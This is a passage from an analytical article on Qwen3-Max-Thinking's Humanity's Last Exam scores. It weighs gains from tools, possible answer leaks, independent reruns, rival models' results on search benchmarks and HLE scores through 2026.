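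The BrowseComp-Plus results are a reason not to read an HLE score with tools as a measure of search skill, although the tests differ in that HLE may also require a model to calculate or prove something. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 30.2 without tools, so most of its 49.8 could have come from knowledge and reasoning it already had. Some of the remaining 19.6 points may have come from confirming a guess it would otherwise have got wrong or abandoned. Checking a guess against a source is good practice for human experts too.

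### Could leaks explain Alibaba's 58.3?

No surviving statement shows whether Alibaba blocked any sites when it produced the 58.3, though the launch table's missing footnotes may have covered this. The lack of a statement is not evidence that the model copied answers. OpenAI did not say whether it blocked any sites for GPT-5.2's score of 45.5.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 19.6-point gain from tools is not suspicious in itself, because Kimi K2 Thinking gained slightly more, 21.0 points, with Hugging Face blocked.

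Heavy mode could increase the effect of leaks on the score. If a single attempt has a 10% chance of finding a leaked answer, eight independent attempts have a 57% chance of finding it at least once. A majority vote might discard an answer that only one attempt found, but a summary could pass it on to every attempt in the next round. Any such effect was probably modest in Alibaba's case, because heavy mode added 8.5 points with tools and 6.3 without them, when the model could not search for leaks.

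The studies of Perplexity's agents and Tongyi DeepResearch put the effect of leaks at roughly half a point to two points. After allowing for the different question sets, Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads Gemini 3 Pro by only one or two points in the standard setting, so an effect of that size could erase the lead. It is too small to erase the 7.3-point lead over Kimi K2 Thinking's heavy mode.

Alibaba could test directly for copying, using the corrections that its own researchers published. A model that reasons well should rarely match the wrong answers in the original key. If Qwen3-Max-Thinking gave those answers much more often with search than without it, leaks would be the likely reason.

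## Later tests of the model and later scores on the exam

### An independent run without tools

On 29 January 2026, three days after the launch, Artificial Analysis published its own results for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The model answered 26% of the HLE questions correctly without tools. That was double the preview version's score, but about four points below the 30.2 in Alibaba's launch table.

Both runs probably used the same 2,158 text-only questions, so a harder set does not explain the gap. Ordinary variation between runs is also unlikely to explain it, since its standard error should be only about one point on that many questions. The two companies must have tested the model under different conditions.

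Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions, one attempt per question and no tools, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another value. Scale AI sets it to 0 on its own leaderboard wherever it can. Artificial Analysis lets a model write as many tokens as its developer permits. It uses the exam makers' marking instructions but a different judge model, currently GPT-5.6 Luna. Without knowing Alibaba's prompt, temperature and judge, readers cannot tell which condition lowered the score.

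DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by a similar amount, from 25.1 in its developer's text-only test to 22 in Artificial Analysis's. The independent test therefore seems to give somewhat lower scores in general, and its result is no particular reason to distrust Alibaba's 30.2. Qwen3-Max-Thinking led DeepSeek V3.2 by 5.1 points in Alibaba's table and by about 4 in the independent test.

Artificial Analysis runs HLE without tools, so its results don't test the 49.8 or the 58.3. No outside run of the model on HLE with tools or in heavy mode is known. This is normal for the exam. In May 2026 the LLM Stats leaderboard listed 74 HLE results, all reported by the developers and none verified. An outsider could at least roughly repeat the test behind the 49.8 with the model's public search and code tools.

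### The other independent results

HLE was one of the model's better tests. The table below compares Qwen3-Max-Thinking with four other Chinese models, using results from Artificial Analysis's January announcement. The Intelligence Index is the firm's average of ten benchmarks.

| Model | Intelligence Index | HLE without tools | AA-Omniscience | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | – | −11 | 1316 |
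| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | 22 | −23 | 1186 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 25 | – | 1192 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 40 | 26 | −34 | 1170 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 40 | 22 | −30 | 1074 |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking beat DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 on HLE but trailed both on the index, so judging it by HLE alone would have placed it too high. GPT-5.2 led the index that month with 51, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48.

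AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge. A correct answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. If right and wrong answers count equally, a model that gets 30 questions in 100 right, gets 64 wrong and declines 6 scores −34. HLE accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing can't lower a model's score. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's −34 was the lowest of the four scores listed, which suggests that it often gave a wrong answer when it should have declined.

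Alibaba's later models did much better on this test. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Qwen3.7-Max scored 14, partly because it declined to answer more than half of the questions.

GDPval-AA is the closest thing to an independent test of how Qwen3-Max-Thinking uses tools. Models prepare presentations, analyses and other office work, with access to a web browser and a command line. Judges compare the results in pairs, and the comparisons produce an Elo rating, the type of rating that chess players have. Kimi K2.5 was 146 points ahead of Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Under the usual Elo formula, that lead corresponds to winning about 70% of direct comparisons:

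1 / (1 + 10^(−146/400)) ≈ 0.70

The new model produced 86 million output tokens across the index's tests, compared with 30 million for its preview version, which had scored 32 on the index. Part of the new model's eight-point improvement may therefore have come from longer reasoning.

### Search benchmarks in Alibaba's February table

In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.5, a smaller model that can also read images. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* compares Qwen3-Max-Thinking with its rivals on several search benchmarks. The table below gives those scores, with Qwen3.5 in the last column.

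| Benchmark | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE with tools | 49.8 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 45.8 | 50.2 | 48.3 |
| BrowseComp | 53.9 | 65.8 | 67.8 | 59.2 | 74.9 | 69.0 or 78.6 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 60.9 | 76.1 | 62.4 | 66.8 | – | 70.3 |
| WideSearch | 57.9 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| Seal-0 | 46.9 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 57.4 | 46.9 |

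Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released on 27 January, had already overtaken Qwen3-Max-Thinking on HLE with tools. Alibaba's lead among models in their ordinary settings therefore lasted one day. The gap is wider than the 0.4 points in the table, which uses Kimi K2.5's score of 50.2 on the full exam. Its text-only score of 51.8 is a better match for Alibaba's 49.8 and puts it 2 points ahead.

The other benchmarks test different kinds of search. BrowseComp has questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, and BrowseComp-zh is its Chinese counterpart. WideSearch requires an agent to collect many pieces of information and arrange them in a table. Seal-0 has questions whose search results tend to conflict or mislead.

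Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the lowest score in the table on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-zh and WideSearch. It was 11.9 points behind GPT-5.2 on BrowseComp and 18.9 behind on WideSearch. On Seal-0 it scored about the same as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Seal-0 has only 111 questions, so each score has a standard error of nearly five points, and the differences among those four models are too small to rank them.

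### Why the HLE lead did not carry over

After allowing for the image questions, Qwen3-Max-Thinking led Gemini 3 Pro by only one or two points on HLE with tools in the standard setting. Its deficits on BrowseComp and WideSearch are several times larger than that lead.

HLE also depends less on searching. A model can answer many of its questions from memory, by reasoning or by running code. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7 on HLE with tools and 56.8 without them. On BrowseComp, according to *Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's system card, it scored 86.9 with tools but 24.0 with neither tools nor time to think. This comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because the model could still reason in the HLE run without tools.

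BrowseComp searches can also be very long. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.11 million tokens per task, about four times what fits in Qwen3-Max-Thinking's context window. An agent on a search that long has to decide what to discard, and the choice can change the score considerably. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.5 scored 69.0 on BrowseComp when the system removed older search results once they reached a set length, and 78.6 with a "discard-all" strategy that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had also used.

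Alibaba does not specify which strategy produced Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 53.9, so a poor choice may account for part of the deficit. But a gain of 9.6 points, the difference between Qwen3.5's two scores, would have raised the score only to 63.5, still below those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Context strategy is an even weaker explanation for the gap on WideSearch. With a 256,000-token window and no context discarded, Qwen3.5 scored 74.0, 16.1 points above Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If Alibaba tested both models in the same way, Qwen3-Max-Thinking was worse at long collection tasks.

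It also scored poorly on other long tasks. On Tool Decathlon, which requires many different software tools, it scored 18.8, compared with 43.8 for GPT-5.2 and 36.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 2, where a model works through a command line, it scored 22.5, while every other model in the table scored above 50. These results suggest that the model is generally weak at long sequences of actions. That weakness would matter less on HLE, where a question may need only one fact or one calculation.

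Qwen3.5 is a useful check on this explanation because it scored 1.5 points lower than Qwen3-Max-Thinking on HLE with tools but at least 15 points higher on both BrowseComp and WideSearch. A developer can evidently make a model much better at long searches without raising its HLE score. Alibaba attributes most of the model's progress after initial training to reinforcement learning on a wider range of harder tasks.

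### Scores with tools from January to November 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic announced on 5 February, was the next model to take the lead on HLE. The Tech Outlook quoted the company's statement that it led all other frontier models on the exam. Opus 4.6 scored 53.1 with tools, 3.3 points above Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 49.8 and 5.2 below its heavy-mode score of 58.3.

By mid-March, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest score, 54.2, on Wizwand's leaderboard *Expert-level Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam 2,158 text-only*. The title is misleading, because the leaderboard includes at least one score for the full exam, Kimi K2.5's 50.2.

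Many of the later scores come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which collects the scores developers report and records how they obtained them. It lists GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses extra computation, separately from the standard GPT-5.5. The most recent scores are from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which compares models at their highest available effort.

The table below shows the scores over the year. Where the release date is uncertain, it gives the month by which the score had appeared.

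| Model | Date in 2026 | Setting | Question set | Score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | Ordinary | Full exam | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | Ordinary (probable) | Full exam (probable) | 53.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | February | Older search results removed | Unknown | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | By March | Ordinary (probable) | Full exam (probable) | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | By March | Ordinary (probable) | Full exam (probable) | 52.1 |
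| Seed-2.0-Pro | By March | Average of three runs | Uncertain | 54.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Up to 3 million tokens | Full exam (probable) | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Standard version, not Pro | Unknown | 52.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research Max | April | Search agent | Full exam | 54.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Extra-high effort | Full exam | 62.1 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Maximum effort | Full exam | 56.0 |
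| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | August (probable) | Maximum effort | Unknown | 60.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | Maximum effort | Full exam | 70.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By November | Highest available effort | Unknown | 57.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | By November | Highest available effort | Unknown | 67.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Highest available effort | Unknown | 74.2 |

The later scores are no easier to compare than those from January. Meta gave Muse Spark a browser and a command line, blocked four sites that could contain the exam, including Hugging Face, and used o3-mini to judge the answers. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge Mythos Preview's answers. DeepSeek's model card does not describe the tools its model used. A difference of two or three points between companies may therefore be due as much to the test setup as to the model.

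Such differences are far too small to explain the increase over the year. Moonshot AI's score on the full exam rose from 50.2 in January to 56.0 in July and 70.0 in October. The October score is 11.7 points above Alibaba's 58.3, even though it covers the image questions that Alibaba probably left out.

GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, scored 57.2, which is surprisingly just below Alibaba's 58.3 from January. Alibaba's score came from heavy mode and probably covers only the text questions. Strict blocking of websites could also lower a score, and Anthropic's comparison table does not list OpenAI's precautions. In its standard setting, which is the closer match, Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 7.4 points lower than GPT-6 Astra.

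#### Tools add less to the newer scores

An online summary of Anthropic's system card gives scores with and without tools for the first four models in the table below, and LLM Reference gives both scores for DeepSeek's.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 | 53.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 |
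| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |

All five gained less from tools than Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose score rose by 19.6 points. Better models probably have less to look up, as Gemini 3 Pro's small gain had already suggested. DeepSeek's model is a partial exception, scoring 1.7 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools and 8.6 above it with them. This may reflect better use of tools, better tools or weaker precautions against leaked answers.

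Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.4 points without tools but trailed it by 1.7 points with them. Alibaba's launch table had shown the same kind of reversal between Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

### The first ordinary run above 58.3

Claude Mythos Preview is the earliest model known to have scored above 58.3 without combining repeated attempts. Anthropic published its system card on 7 April 2026, ten weeks after Alibaba's announcement. No score on Wizwand's list in mid-March was above 54.2, and Mythos Preview was still first on the LLM Stats leaderboard in May. Of the other models LLM Reference names, Muse Spark 1.1 was the next to score above 58.3, in July.

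According to the summary of the system card, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code, and it condensed its working history every 50,000 tokens. It could use up to 3 million tokens per question in total, about twice the most that StepFun's PaCoRe used per HLE question. Alibaba has not published heavy mode's token use, so outsiders cannot tell whether it used more computation per question than Mythos Preview.

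Both designs used summaries. Heavy mode summarised several attempts before starting the next round, and Mythos Preview summarised one long attempt as it went along. A single long attempt offers less protection against an early mistake, but it lets the model follow up every new piece of evidence.

Mythos Preview's higher score with tools came mostly from what the model already knew and how well it reasoned, rather than from better tools or longer searches. Without tools it scored 56.8, which is 1.5 points below Alibaba's 58.3 with tools and 20.3 points above the 36.5 that heavy mode reached without them.

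An independent test later found that the model performed at a similar level without tools. By August 2026, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 55.5, for Claude Fable 5. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had scored 26 on the same set of questions in January, and had needed tools to reach 49.8.

### How developers and testers use the exam now

Developers still report HLE scores. Moonshot AI included the exam in its launch table for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and Anthropic did the same for its new models in November. But coverage is no longer complete, as one of the five columns in Anthropic's comparison has a dash instead of an HLE score with tools.

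The room for improvement on the original questions is also shrinking. If about 15% of the answer keys are wrong, as the exam makers' review suggests, a model that never copies an answer can score only about 85. Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2 is within 11 points of that limit and corresponds to about 87% of the questions with correct keys. As scores approach the limit, differences between models depend more on the disputed questions and how the judge grades them.

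Artificial Analysis included the original exam in its Intelligence Index up to version 4.3.2. Version 5.0 replaced it with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI produced the set by cleaning and refining the original exam with help from researchers. Artificial Analysis gives models one attempt at each question, without tools, and the result counts for 10% of the index.

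The new set leaves no doubt about the image questions. It has 272 of them, and a model that cannot read images receives only their text but still has all 1,000 questions counted in its score. Suppose a text-only model answers 30% of the other 728 questions correctly and none of the 272. Its score would be about 22%, instead of the 30% it would get if the image questions did not count:

(0.30 × 728) / 1,000 ≈ 22%

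Qwen3-Max-Thinking is text-only, so the rule would put it at a disadvantage it did not face in the January test. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 Max Thinking* marks the model as deprecated and directs readers to a newer release, Qwen3.6 Max Preview.
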